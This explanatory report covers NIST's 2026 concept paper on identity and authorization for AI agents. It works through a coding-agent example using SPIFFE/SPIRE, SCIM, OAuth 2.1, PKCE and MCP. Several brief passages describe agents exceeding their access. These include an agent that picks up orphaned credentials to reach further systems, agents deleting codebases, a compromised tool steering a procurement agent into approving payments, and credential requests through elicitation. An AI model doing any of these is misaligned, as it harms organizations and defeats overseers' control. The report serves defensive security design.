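# The NIST concept paper on software and AI agent identity and authorization (2026)

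## What NIST published and the ideas it builds on

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a ten-page draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidelines for American industry. It covers AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to choose and take actions toward a goal with limited human supervision. Harold Booth, Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Joshua Roberts wrote the draft. NIST published it on February 5, 2026 and accepted comments until April 2.

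The four authors want to know how an organization can tell its agents apart from its employees and from one another, check that each agent is the one it appears to be, and control what it may do. They propose testing in a laboratory how well the identity standards that companies already use for people and programs work for agents. They do not propose any new technology. NIST calls this kind of document a concept paper, meaning an early draft that describes a possible project and asks for comments.

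### Two calls for comment

The paper appeared twelve days before the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which was launched on February 17 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests commercial AI systems. The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, set out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. It also listed two open calls for outside contributions, the concept paper and a request for information that CAISI had published on January 8, with answers due on March 9.

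NIST's *Super intelligence* page cites an executive order of September 29, 2026 that directed the agency to adopt the term "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The documents from early 2026 all use the older names.

The two calls cover different topics. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI asked about the dangers that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system. An attacker may feed the model hostile data, during training or in use, or plant a backdoor in it. A model that nobody has tampered with may also do harm, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. CAISI set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flawed authentication.

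Booth and colleagues start from much of what CAISI set aside: how an agent proves its identity, where its permissions come from, and who answers for what it does. They describe their questions as complementing CAISI's. Both calls cover human approval of an agent's actions and prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. But CAISI wanted material for guidelines and its own security evaluations, while Booth and colleagues wanted help deciding what to build.

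In May 2026 NIST published a digest of the answers to CAISI's call, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The concept paper is based on much the same premise. Agreement among commenters is only opinion, and a working demonstration would test the premise better.

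### From comments to a practice guide

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, would run that demonstration. NCCoE's *How We Work* describes three stages. In the first, staff define a problem with industry and publish a draft project description for comment. In the second, they announce the capabilities they need in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Interested vendors send a letter of interest and sign a cooperative research agreement, under which each contributes a product and the expertise to run it. In the third, the team installs and connects the products and fixes problems until the design works.

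The result is usually a practice guide in NIST's Special Publication 1800 series. NIST describes these guides as "how to" documents. They give the components, installation steps and settings that another organization would need to rebuild all or part of the example system. Including a product in a guide does not mean that NIST endorses it, and readers can substitute other products that follow the same standards.

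The concept paper comes before even the first of those stages, and it is not quite consistent about how firm the plan is. In one passage the NCCoE "is planning a project"; in another it is only considering a demonstration, and the abstract leaves open whether some other output would be better. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Even so, in November 2026 the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description yet to come.

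The concept paper contains proposals and questions but no requirements, and a practice guide would be an example that companies could copy or ignore. But the paper also draws on existing NIST guidelines from another series, Special Publication 800, and federal law or policy can make individual guidelines in that series mandatory for government agencies. NIST notes that other organizations adopt them voluntarily unless a contract obliges them to comply.

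### How the paper models an agent

The notice that accompanied the draft, NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026), defines AI agents as software systems that "use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks", which would include a good deal of ordinary automation. Booth and colleagues are more specific, and the sequence of steps they describe is the useful part for access control. An agent receives instructions, which shape what further context it fetches from other resources. It then processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response.

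A diagram in the paper's appendix separates the agent from its "reasoning model", such as a large language model. The agent is the program that calls tools and collects documents. It passes what it has collected to the model, then fetches whatever else the model's output calls for. This cycle can repeat many times.

For example, a developer named Maya works at a company that runs a coding agent. A ticket in the company's bug tracker, written by someone else, reports that checkout fails whenever a customer enters a discount code. Maya asks the coding agent to fix it. The agent program passes her request to the model, whose first output calls for the ticket. After the model receives the ticket, its outputs call for the source files behind the checkout page, a test run, an edit, and another test run, in that order. Once the tests pass, the coding agent asks a second agent, which handles deployment,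 to put the fix on the company's live servers, and then reports back to Maya.

After Maya typed one sentence, the two agents together used the bug tracker, the code repository, the test system and the live servers, in a sequence nobody had written down beforehand. Each system had to grant or refuse an agent access.

### Identification, authentication and authorization

Organizations make such decisions through identity and access management (IAM), the systems they use to record who their users and programs are and what each may do. IAM involves three separate jobs.

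Identification gives the agent a name. The company needs an entry for the coding agent that is distinct from the entries for Maya, the deployment agent, and any other copy of the coding agent that a colleague is running at the same time.

Authentication verifies a party's claimed identity. When a program contacts the code repository under the coding agent's name, the repository requires a credential, which may be a key, a certificate, a password or a token. The check is only as reliable as the credential. If anyone who copies a password can use it, a correct password shows little more than that the caller has it.

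Authorization means deciding what an identified party may do. The repository might let the coding agent propose a change to the checkout code but block its access to the payroll code. The usual aim is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

Getting one of these right does not make up for getting another wrong. If only the deployment agent may deploy, the live servers should reject a deployment request from the coding agent, even if they have correctly verified its identity. The same rule gives no protection if any program can pass itself off as the deployment agent.

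### Why existing accounts fit badly

Most organizations already have employee accounts, which belong to people, and service accounts, which belong to programs such as a nightly database backup job. Maya could probably get the coding agent running on either kind within minutes.

Suppose Maya lends the agent her own login. The repository and its log then attribute everything the agent does to her. If a file disappears, nobody can tell whether she or the agent deleted it. This is impersonation, and Fisher and Galluzzo warn against it in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post that draws on comments NIST received on the concept paper. They write that the gap in accountability matters most where a party must not be able to deny a transaction later, as in finance or the sharing of health records. The post opened a series that continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent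 Identity Management Systems* (2026).

The login also gives the agent access to everything Maya can reach, though it needs only one repository for the ticket. Her company granted that access assuming a person would use it, at a person's speed and with some sense of what to leave alone. An agent may try many routes to its goal in quick succession, and Fisher and Galluzzo cite the deletion of entire datasets or codebases as one possible result.

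A service account solves the first problem, since the log at least identifies a program. But service accounts suit programs whose behavior is known in advance. A backup job reads the same databases every night, so an administrator can list its permissions once. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An administrator will be tempted to grant such an agent every permission a future ticket might require.

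An ordinary service account also does not identify Maya. If ten developers use the coding agent through one account, the repository cannot determine which of them is behind a given change, so it cannot block a change that developer has no right to make. Service accounts often rely on a static API key, a long-lived secret string that a program sends with each request. Such a key does not prove identity, as Fisher and Galluzzo point out, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs.

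They propose giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the person or system that operates it. Under this arrangement, called delegation, the repository would identify both the coding agent and Maya, the person it is acting for. Fisher and Galluzzo regard most of the problems as old ones that agents make worse, and think many agent deployments can reuse existing methods.

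One reader objected under the post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. That seems right. An agent authorized to edit the checkout code can still write a bad fix, and no identity system will stop it. But an identity system can keep the bad fix out of payroll and record where it came from.

### What the project would cover

Booth and colleagues name five areas of interest. The first is identification, which would let access systems distinguish agents from people and handle actions ranging from those a person must approve to those the agent takes alone. Authorization covers how agents receive rights and how systems enforce the limits. Access delegation would link an agent to a specific user, so that somebody remains accountable for automated actions. Logging would tie each action to the agent that took it. Tracking data flows would record where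 prompts and other inputs came from (their provenance), so that a system can weigh the risk before it lets an agent act. For example, if the text of Maya's ticket came from an anonymous member of the public, the request to deploy might deserve a closer look.

Authentication and prompt injection are missing from that list, though each has its own group of questions for the public.

The paper proposes three possible use cases, all inside organizations. In the first, agents help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars, drafting policy documents and recommending decisions. In the second, agents analyze security information and either recommend a response or carry it out. This use is riskier because the data are so sensitive. The third is software development and deployment, which is Maya's case.

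Two of the three things the project excludes are language models working only from their training data and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers. The paper gives no reason for excluding retrieval-augmented generation, and the distinction between these systems and agents is less clear than it looks. They also take instructions, fetch context and return a response, and the action step is optional in the paper's own model. CAISI drew the boundary more clearly by excluding from its request only retrieval systems that aren't set up to act autonomously.

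The third exclusion, which covers external agents from untrusted sources, has larger consequences. The project would not deal with these agents because an organization has more control over its own agents and a better view of them. Maya's case qualifies because both of her agents belong to her employer, but it would not if the deployment agent belonged to an unknown outside firm. NIST left open the possibility of covering public-facing agents and individuals' own agents in later rounds, but some commenters disputed the exclusion.

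For the work inside those limits, the paper lists six standards and three sets of NIST guidelines.

| Standard or guideline | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Lets agents find and use external tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 and extensions | Issues access tokens, digital passes that tell a service what the holder may do there |
| OpenID Connect | Builds on OAuth to convey who a user is |
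| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Issues cryptographic identities to running programs |
| System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) | Creates, updates and removes identities across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Expresses access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes |
| NIST SP 800-207 | Zero trust: being inside the network earns no access by itself |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Guidelines on digital identity |
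| NISTIR 8587 | Guidelines on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse |

The last of these was still a draft when the concept paper appeared, and NIST (2026) issued the final version on September 15. The concept paper calls the selection provisional and invites other suggestions. Other standards may be needed, since these six deal mainly with identity and access, and none has record-keeping or data tracking as its main purpose.

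## Naming an agent and proving its identity

Booth and colleagues ask what metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with each task. They also ask whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organization, and how anyone would enforce that. They then ask what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and how organizations should issue, update and revoke its keys. They don't answer these questions, but two of the standards they list, SPIFFE for running programs and SCIM for accounts, could supply some answers.

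A company settles most of this for an employee on the first day of work. Doing the same for an agent is harder because the company can copy it, give it a new model and delete it in one afternoon, and twenty copies may be running at once.

### What belongs in the identity

At a minimum, an agent's name has to be unique wherever other systems rely on it. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company that sent NIST a comment, would give every agent a unique identifier within its operating environment, plus metadata that includes the organization that owns the agent. Recording the owner makes it possible to hold that organization accountable, since the agent itself can't be penalized.

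A unique name does not stop lookalikes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious agents under names that match or resemble legitimate ones. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance, including the US National Security Agency, which announced it in a press release on April 30 (NSA, 2026). They want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", a party with its own keys or certificates, and organizations to keep a trusted registry and refuse any agent or key that is not in it. Under that rule, Maya's company would refuse a fake deployment agent, however convincing its name, because nobody had registered its key.

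The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives a longer list of metadata. The coalition is an industry group, and the paper's contributors include staff of Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco, which sell identity or security products. The list's fairly stable attributes are the agent's tools, skills, knowledge bases, configuration and model version, and a code hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the program's files that changes if any file changes. The paper lists temporary facts separately, such as the current task, the operating environment and the person the agent is acting for. This partly answers NIST's question about fixed and temporary metadata, because a record can hold both.

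The paper is less consistent about the identity itself. In the opening summary, the Coalition for Secure AI proposes a short-lived identity, but elsewhere it recommends a unique one that lasts for the agent's whole life. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent has a lasting entry in the registry and each running copy has a temporary name and key. The paper's worked example, an agent that processes invoices, does roughly this. The platform registers a card describing the agent's code, configuration and policy, then issues a separate identity to the running copy.

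Maya's company would need both permanent and task-long names. With only a permanent name, it could not tell Maya's copy of the agent from a colleague's, so it would have to stop both to stop one. With only task-long names, it might never notice that the same agent had broken the checkout page on each of its last four tickets.

### When a changed agent is still the same agent

Suppose the company moves the coding agent to a newer model. The agent keeps its name, owner and job, but it may behave quite differently, and whoever approved it for the checkout code tested the old model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the identity stable and recording each version, so that investigators can link any behavior to a specific state of the agent. For agents that need higher assurance, it also recommends a signed manifest that lists the approved code and can also cover the model. A check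 at run time then confirms that the agent has loaded what the manifest lists. This is a form of attestation, which means producing cryptographic evidence of what software is running and where. If the check fails, the system blocks high-impact actions and starts revoking the agent's identity. Without the check, an attacker could swap the approved model for another while the agent kept its credentials.

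This works best when the company runs the model itself. Many agents call a vendor's model over the internet, and a company cannot compute the fingerprint of a model it does not hold. It has only the vendor's version label and must trust the vendor not to change the model behind it. A record may therefore list both a code version and a model version even though the company has verified only the code.

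Developers write an agent's standing instructions in a file, which the company can fingerprint like any other. Maya's request also instructs the agent, but it is new every time. If the agent's identity covered her request, each new request would create a new agent identity, so her request belongs in the log instead.

A new tool can matter more for access than a new model. A coding agent that gains the ability to run commands on the customer database poses a different risk, even if its model and instructions have not changed. The Coalition for Secure AI classifies the toolset as a static attribute, which seems optimistic for agents that discover tools while they run, as the Model Context Protocol allows.

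Organizations also need to decide whether copies of an agent share an identity. The coalition describes identities that cover one version of a model, one function in a shared system, or one running instance, and suggests per-instance identities for sensitive or regulated data. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents also create sub-agents. If Maya's copy starts a sub-agent to run the tests, that sub-agent needs its own temporary name, or the log will mix its actions with those of its parent.

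The organization has to decide whether software is still "the same agent" after a change, because no fact about the software settles the question. A sensible rule would be to keep the name while the job and the owner stay the same, and to record every version change. The agent should also go back for approval after any change that could lead it to do something its reviewers never considered.

### A record for Maya's coding agent

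Under that rule, the registry entry for Maya's coding agent might look like this, with the details of one running copy included.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://shop.example/coding-agent` |
| Running copy | Copy 7f3a, started for Maya on May 11, 2026 at 9:12 |
| Owner | Developer tools team |
| Responsible person | Omar, the team's lead engineer |
| Agent software | Version 4.2, with the fingerprint of the signed build |
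| Model | Vendor's name and version label |
| Standing instructions | Revision 31 |
| Tools | Bug tracker, code repository, test system, deployment requests |
| Where it may run | Containers in the company's development cluster |
| Permitted uses | Propose fixes to the storefront code; request a deployment |
| Status | Active |
| Expiry | Registry entry: August 31, 2026, unless Omar renews it. Certificate for this copy: one hour |

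Omar is the responsible person because Maya is only one of the agent's users. If version 4.2 is faulty for everyone, somebody has to be able to fix it or switch it off. The "permitted uses" field describes what the agent is for, but it doesn't block anything until the company writes matching access rules. The August expiry date is meant to make Omar decide every few months whether the company still wants the agent.

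In response to NIST's question about hardware, software and organizations, Spruce Systems would tie an agent's identity to all three, so that others can attribute its actions and hold an organization accountable. An organization can enforce its own tie by controlling who issues the agent's credentials, and the software tie by checking the software's fingerprint. The hardware tie is harder to enforce because cloud platforms routinely move programs between machines, and an identifier that contained a serial number would become invalid with every move. It is more practical to leave the serial number out of the identifier and check the machine whenever the agent collects a credential.

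### Proving identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open specifications for workload identity, which is an identity issued to a running program rather than a person. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE. Engineers designed both for ordinary services in data centers, before there were AI agents of the kind the NIST paper covers.

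A SPIFFE identifier has the form shown in the first row of the table. The part right after the two slashes is the trust domain, which covers all the systems that rely on one issuing authority, here Maya's company. The rest is a path that administrators choose. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample identifier includes the agent's role in the path, which makes logs easier to read but requires changing the identifier whenever the role changes.

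Before anything can run, an administrator adds an entry to the SPIRE server. The entry specifies an identifier, the machines where it can be issued, and the properties a program must have to receive it. For the coding agent, those properties could be the container image it starts from and the system account it runs under.

The server then has to check the machine. Each machine runs a small SPIRE program, which SPIRE's developers call an "agent", though it is unrelated to AI. This program sends the server evidence of which machine it is on. In a cloud, the evidence can be a document about the machine signed by the cloud provider. On a company's own hardware, it can come from a key held in a security chip. If the evidence is valid, the server gives the program an identity of its own and tells it which entries apply to that machine.

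SPIRE then checks the running program. When the coding agent starts, it requests its identity from the local SPIRE program. It doesn't present a password or key, so nobody has to store a secret in its files. The local program identifies the calling process through the operating system, looks up properties such as its user account and container image, and compares them with the entries from the server. If no entry matches, the coding agent gets no identity.

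If an entry matches, the local program creates a private and public key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server signs a certificate that links this key to the agent's identifier. The coding agent receives the certificate and the private key, which never leaves the machine. By default the certificate lasts an hour.

The agent can now prove its identity to the code repository. When the two connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. This is called mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures web traffic, where usually only the website proves its identity.

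Well before the hour is up, the local program automatically obtains a new certificate and passes it to the agent. To cut the agent off, an administrator deletes its entry on the server. Renewal then stops, and the last certificate expires within the hour. An agent can make hundreds of changes in a few minutes, so for sensitive systems the company would also want services to check the registry at each request.

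### What the certificate proves

The repository can confirm that SPIRE recently matched the caller to the description of the coding agent, on a machine the company recognizes, which is much more than a password shows. But the identity applies to a process, and one process may contain several agents. If the company runs a coding agent and a code-review agent inside the same program, the operating system reports one process and both agents receive the same identity.

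The certificate also doesn't indicate what the model will do. Maya's copy would hold the same certificate whether the ticket contained an honest bug report or hidden instructions from an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent took those actions under its own identity. Narrower access would have helped in that case, but better authentication would not have.

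The coding agent's identity also depends on whoever runs the SPIRE server, because an administrator who controls the server can issue that identity to any program. A reader writing from experience at a company called Hushmesh made a similar objection in a comment on NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity. The reader argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the domain that operates it, including those of its staff and key management, and that these weaknesses accumulate when agents from several organizations work together. The objection is weaker within a single company, which already has to trust its own administrators.

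### When the agent runs as Maya

None of these mechanisms help if the agent uses Maya's identity. That happens if she lends it her login, but it can also happen without her sharing a password. In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo describe how many developers like to run a coding agent on their own laptop, under the account they are logged in to. If Maya does this, the agent can do whatever she can do on that machine.

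This is a problem for SPIRE's second check, which relies on the operating system to tell programs apart. The user account is one of the main things the operating system reports, and on Maya's laptop, her text editor, her terminal and the agent all run under the same account. SPIRE could check the agent's file location or fingerprint instead. But programs under one account can usually read each other's files, so the agent could still find and use the access keys and saved logins that Maya's other tools have left on the disk. Outside services would then be unable to tell the agent from Maya.

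Fisher and Galluzzo add that local agents make it hard to keep a central registry. Like a borrowed login, these agents also make it unclear who is accountable for an action. This undermines non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. For example, a developer who deleted a customer table by hand could blame the agent.

The post describes sharing credentials with agents as common but gives no figures, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The motive is easy to understand. One reader commented that each of the habits it describes was once "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance alone will not change them.

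Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will keep using local agents. They suggest running them in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where an agent can execute code but has access to little else. A container also lets the operating system distinguish the agent from Maya, so the agent can have its own identity on her laptop. For this to work, the agent must stay out of her home folder, which some developers will find inconvenient.

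An agent whose identity is separate from the user's can still end up impersonating the user if it asks for their password. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets requests for more information reach the user during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that elicitation could be used to ask for credentials. The protocol's documentation advises against using it for sensitive information.

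### Opening and closing accounts

A certificate lets the repository recognize the coding agent, but many business systems also require an account with a profile and settings. SCIM automates creating, updating and closing these accounts. The company's central identity system sends each connected service a standard message containing the new agent's record, and the service creates an account. When something changes, such as the responsible person, the central system sends the changed fields. To close the account, it sends a delete request or marks the account inactive. SCIM only manages accounts, and Booth and colleagues point out that it provides neither authentication nor authorization.

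SCIM also fits agents imperfectly. The core standard, from 2015, defines records for users and groups but not for agents. A company can add custom fields, but then every connected service has to support them. Or it can enter the coding agent as a user, but then the agent may appear in the staff directory next to Maya.

Removing an agent's account is the step an organization is most likely to miss. Maya will complain if an agent she needs has no account, because she cannot start work without it, but nobody complains when the account stays open after the project ends. When a person leaves, the personnel department records a date that can trigger the closing of all their accounts, but an abandoned agent has no such date. If Omar resigns, the company will close his accounts, but the coding agent may keep running with him still listed as the person responsible for it.

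SCIM cannot fix this alone, because it delivers the delete request but does not determine when that request is sent. The request also reaches only the services the company has connected. If someone pasted a key for an outside testing service into the agent's settings, that key will keep working after every SCIM account is deleted. Access tokens that a service has already issued may also remain valid until they expire.

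Leftover credentials are more dangerous when other agents can find them. Fisher and Galluzzo warn in NIST's post that an agent pursuing its goal may come across orphaned credentials and use them to gain further access. A forgotten test agent's credentials could give the coding agent access to systems it was never supposed to reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the registry with the set of live agents. This would reveal entries for agents no longer in use, as well as live agents that were never registered. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the steps for retiring an agent: revoking its identity and tokens, erasing its private keys, dealing with any sensitive data it holds, and canceling rights it has passed on to others. The logs stay, since investigators may need them. An expiry date, like the one in Omar's registry entry, is cruder than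 these measures, but it works even if everyone forgets to carry them out.

### How strict to be

Both guidance documents recommend giving each agent its own identity and a place in a registry, and replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that the system that builds the agent should sign the finished software, and the system that launches it should request an identity for that signed version. Credentials should come from a separate secure store and never be kept in the agent's own files. A replacement key should go into service before the old one stops working, so that the agent does not fail halfway through a task.

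The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to produce fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and to show that they are running unmodified code, while the coalition scales its requirements to risk. An agent that answers routine questions from public information can use a short-lived service account with narrow permissions. Agents that handle money, personal data or system administration get the full set of controls. For the most capable of these, the coalition recommends generating keys inside a protected area of the processor. The processor then produces a signed measurement of the code running there, and an attestation service checks that measurement before issuing a credential.

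Grading by risk seems more realistic, since a company that has to apply the heaviest controls to every calendar assistant will probably look for ways around them. It depends on someone grading the agents correctly and regrading them when their tools change. The coalition also borrows the identity assurance levels from NIST's digital identity guidelines, so that a low-risk agent may simply assert its identity while a riskier one needs credentials from a trusted party. NIST developed those levels to check the identities of people, who have passports and driver's licenses, and an agent's closest equivalent is probably the signature on its software.

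One of the coalition's patterns lets a "crew" of collaborating agents share one service-account identity, although the first phase of the coalition's own adoption plan includes eliminating shared accounts. The pattern looks like a mistake for a case such as Maya's. If the coding agent and the deployment agent shared an identity, the live servers could not accept deployments from one and refuse them from the other.

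The government agencies are more cautious about using agents at all. They advise organizations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and putting code on a shop's live servers is hard to describe that way. Taken literally, their advice would let Maya's coding agent propose a fix but leave the deployment to a person or to conventional software. Both documents rest on expert judgment, and neither reports testing the measures it recommends.

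### Identity beyond one system

SPIFFE is simplest to use when one authority issues every certificate and the two programs connect directly, but the connection is often indirect. A request from the coding agent may pass through a gateway that ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, so the service behind it receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The systems on either side may also belong to different cloud providers.

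The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on such cases called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Part of its work is on credentials that travel with a request, so that the caller's identity can still be proved after the request passes through the gateway. In NIST's post, Fisher and Galluzzo describe WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth, both of which companies can use now. For now, a company would therefore build on SPIFFE and leave room to adopt WIMSE later.

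The IETF had not settled how to identify agents by the end of 2026. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the subject kept coming up at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, both in the WIMSE and OAuth groups and in a separate exploratory session on how agents delegate work and how others can trace it. Flanagan found much of the discussion familiar because standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and privacy for decades.

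Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how doing so affects the people they act for. If only Maya uses a particular copy of the coding agent, a permanent identifier for that copy in practice identifies Maya. Her company may want the identifier for that reason. But an outside service that received it with every request could use it to track her work from month to month, so privacy is a reason to show outsiders only the temporary name.

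## How an agent obtains and uses access tokens

A certificate identifies the coding agent to the code repository, but it doesn't show whether Maya wants the agent to change code for her. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. The main candidate among the standards they list is OAuth, which lets Maya give the agent limited access to a service through an access token instead of her password.

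### Maya approves the coding agent

In OAuth terms, Maya is the resource owner, the coding agent is the client, and the repository is the resource server. The authorization server is her company's login system, which signs Maya in and issues the tokens.

The exchange begins when the coding agent sends the repository a request without a token. The repository rejects the request with a reply that identifies the right authorization server and lists the permissions required, known as scopes in OAuth. Reading code and proposing a change might require different scopes.

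The agent then generates a long random secret and computes its hash, a value from which nobody can recover the secret. It opens Maya's browser at the authorization server and passes the hash, its client identifier, the scopes it is requesting, the repository's address, and the address the browser should return to.

Maya signs in on the authorization server's own page, so the agent never sees her password. The page then shows that the coding agent has requested permission to read code and propose changes on her behalf, and she clicks "Allow". She has approved two scopes for one repository. Her approval isn't limited to the checkout bug, so it would also cover a rewrite of the search page.

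The authorization server sends the user's browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a short string that the agent can exchange once for a token. Because the code travels through the browser, a malicious extension might copy it. The agent therefore sends the code directly to the authorization server along with a secret whose hash it sent earlier. The server hashes the secret and checks that the two hashes match, so someone who copied only the code can't complete the exchange. This technique is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

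If the hashes match, the server issues an access token, which the agent attaches to every request it sends to the repository. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can later exchange for new access tokens without asking Maya again.

Some agents, such as one that scans a repository for outdated libraries every night, have no user. OAuth lets such an agent exchange its own credential for a token. A workload certificate can serve as that credential if the authorization server accepts it.

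### What the token contains

Maya's company would probably use JSON Web Tokens, which Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, describe as sets of claims that can be signed, encrypted or both. In transit, such a token is a long string of letters and digits. Decoded, the coding agent's token might look like this, with the web addresses shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
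  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "code.shop.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "coding-agent",
  "scope": "repo:read repo:propose",
  "iat": 1778490900,
  "exp": 1778492700,
  "jti": "b81c4e"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the repository does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The authorization server that issued the token | Accepts only issuers it trusts |
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose access the agent is using | Looks up what Maya herself may do |
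| `aud` (audience) | The one service that should accept the token | Rejects the token if this is another service's address |
| `client_id` | The software that asked for the token | Applies any rules specific to the coding agent |
| `scope` | The permissions Maya approved | Refuses any action outside them |
| `iat` (issued at) | May 11, 2026, 9:15 UTC, in seconds since 1970 | Can reject tokens older than its own limit |
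| `exp` (expiry) | 9:45 the same morning | Rejects the token after that time |
| `jti` (token ID) | A serial number | Can record it to trace the token's use |

The authorization server signs these fields with a private key, and the repository verifies the signature with the matching public key. If the agent added a scope to its token, the signature would no longer match. Signing does not encrypt the fields, so anyone who obtains this token can read Maya's name in it.

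The scope limits which of Maya's rights the agent can use but gives her no new ones. If she has no access to the payroll code, the repository should deny the agent access to it too, even if the agent's token is valid and includes `repo:read`.

The token contains both Maya's name and the agent's, so the repository can distinguish the agent's work from hers, which it couldn't do if they shared a login. It can't distinguish between two copies of the agent working for Maya, because their tokens would have the same subject and client. The company could add a custom field to identify the copy, but the repository would have to be set up to use it.

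### What OpenID Connect adds

An access token is meant for the repository. The agent's own software may also need to identify the user who has just signed in, for example to load Maya's settings instead of a colleague's. OpenID Connect adds a signed ID token for this purpose. It identifies the user and the server that signed her in, and it can include the time and method of the sign-in. Its audience is the coding agent, so the repository should reject an ID token presented in place of an access token.

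Booth and colleagues expect OpenID Connect to help with both agents and the people who use them, but in this exchange it identifies only Maya. The ID token records that she signed in at 9:15, which is no evidence that she is watching when the agent edits a file at 9:40.

### How OAuth 2.1 differs from 2.0

OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. OAuth 2.1 is still a draft, and it mostly combines the original standard with security advice that came later.

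The OAuth 2.1 draft drops a method from OAuth 2.0 in which an app asked for the user's password and exchanged it for a token. This may be the most useful change for agents, because an agent that asks Maya for her password can no longer claim to follow the standard. The draft also drops a method that delivered the access token through the browser's address bar, and it bans tokens in web addresses generally, since addresses end up in browser histories and server logs.

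Two other changes protect the authorization code. PKCE, which began as an optional extension, becomes a normal part of the exchange. The return address must exactly match one that the client registered. Some older servers accepted partial matches, which could let an attacker send the code to their own page.

The OAuth 2.1 draft still allows bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A thief could therefore use a bearer token stolen from an agent that fully complies with the draft.

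### How MCP uses OAuth

Maya's agent reaches the repository through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers the repository's functions to agents as tools. MCP added its OAuth 2.1 framework in March 2025, according to that month's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The exchange described above follows the current rules, which are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the MCP version dated July 28, 2026.

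Under MCP, the agent must specify the server it wants to use both when it sends Maya to the login page and when it exchanges the code. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this audience binding works only if the authorization server supports it. But if an authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE, the agent must refuse to continue.

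An MCP server often has to call another service. It must obtain a separate token for that service and must not forward the agent's token. Otherwise, a bug-tracker tool that received a widely accepted token could use it anywhere Maya has access.

Agents often discover partway through a task that they need more access. Suppose Maya's agent tries to start a test run but lacks the required scope. The MCP server rejects the request and lists the missing scope. The agent can then send Maya back to the login page to approve it. The agent's new authorization request should include the scopes it asked for before as well as the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs.

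This rule is convenient, but it conflicts with least privilege. After five such refusals, the agent may hold one token that covers everything it has needed all day. An organization could limit this accumulation of access by giving the agent a new, narrow token at the start of each ticket.

MCP makes authorization optional, which also leaves a large gap in these protections. The OAuth rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. An MCP server that runs locally on Maya's laptop should instead take its credentials "from the environment", which in practice often means an API key in a settings file.

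### What has changed since the concept paper

The November 2025 version of MCP was current when NIST published the concept paper. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, that version added the mid-task requests for more scopes and a second way for agents to look up an authorization server's details, borrowed from OpenID Connect. The July 2026 version keeps the same basic exchange and fixes several weaknesses around it.

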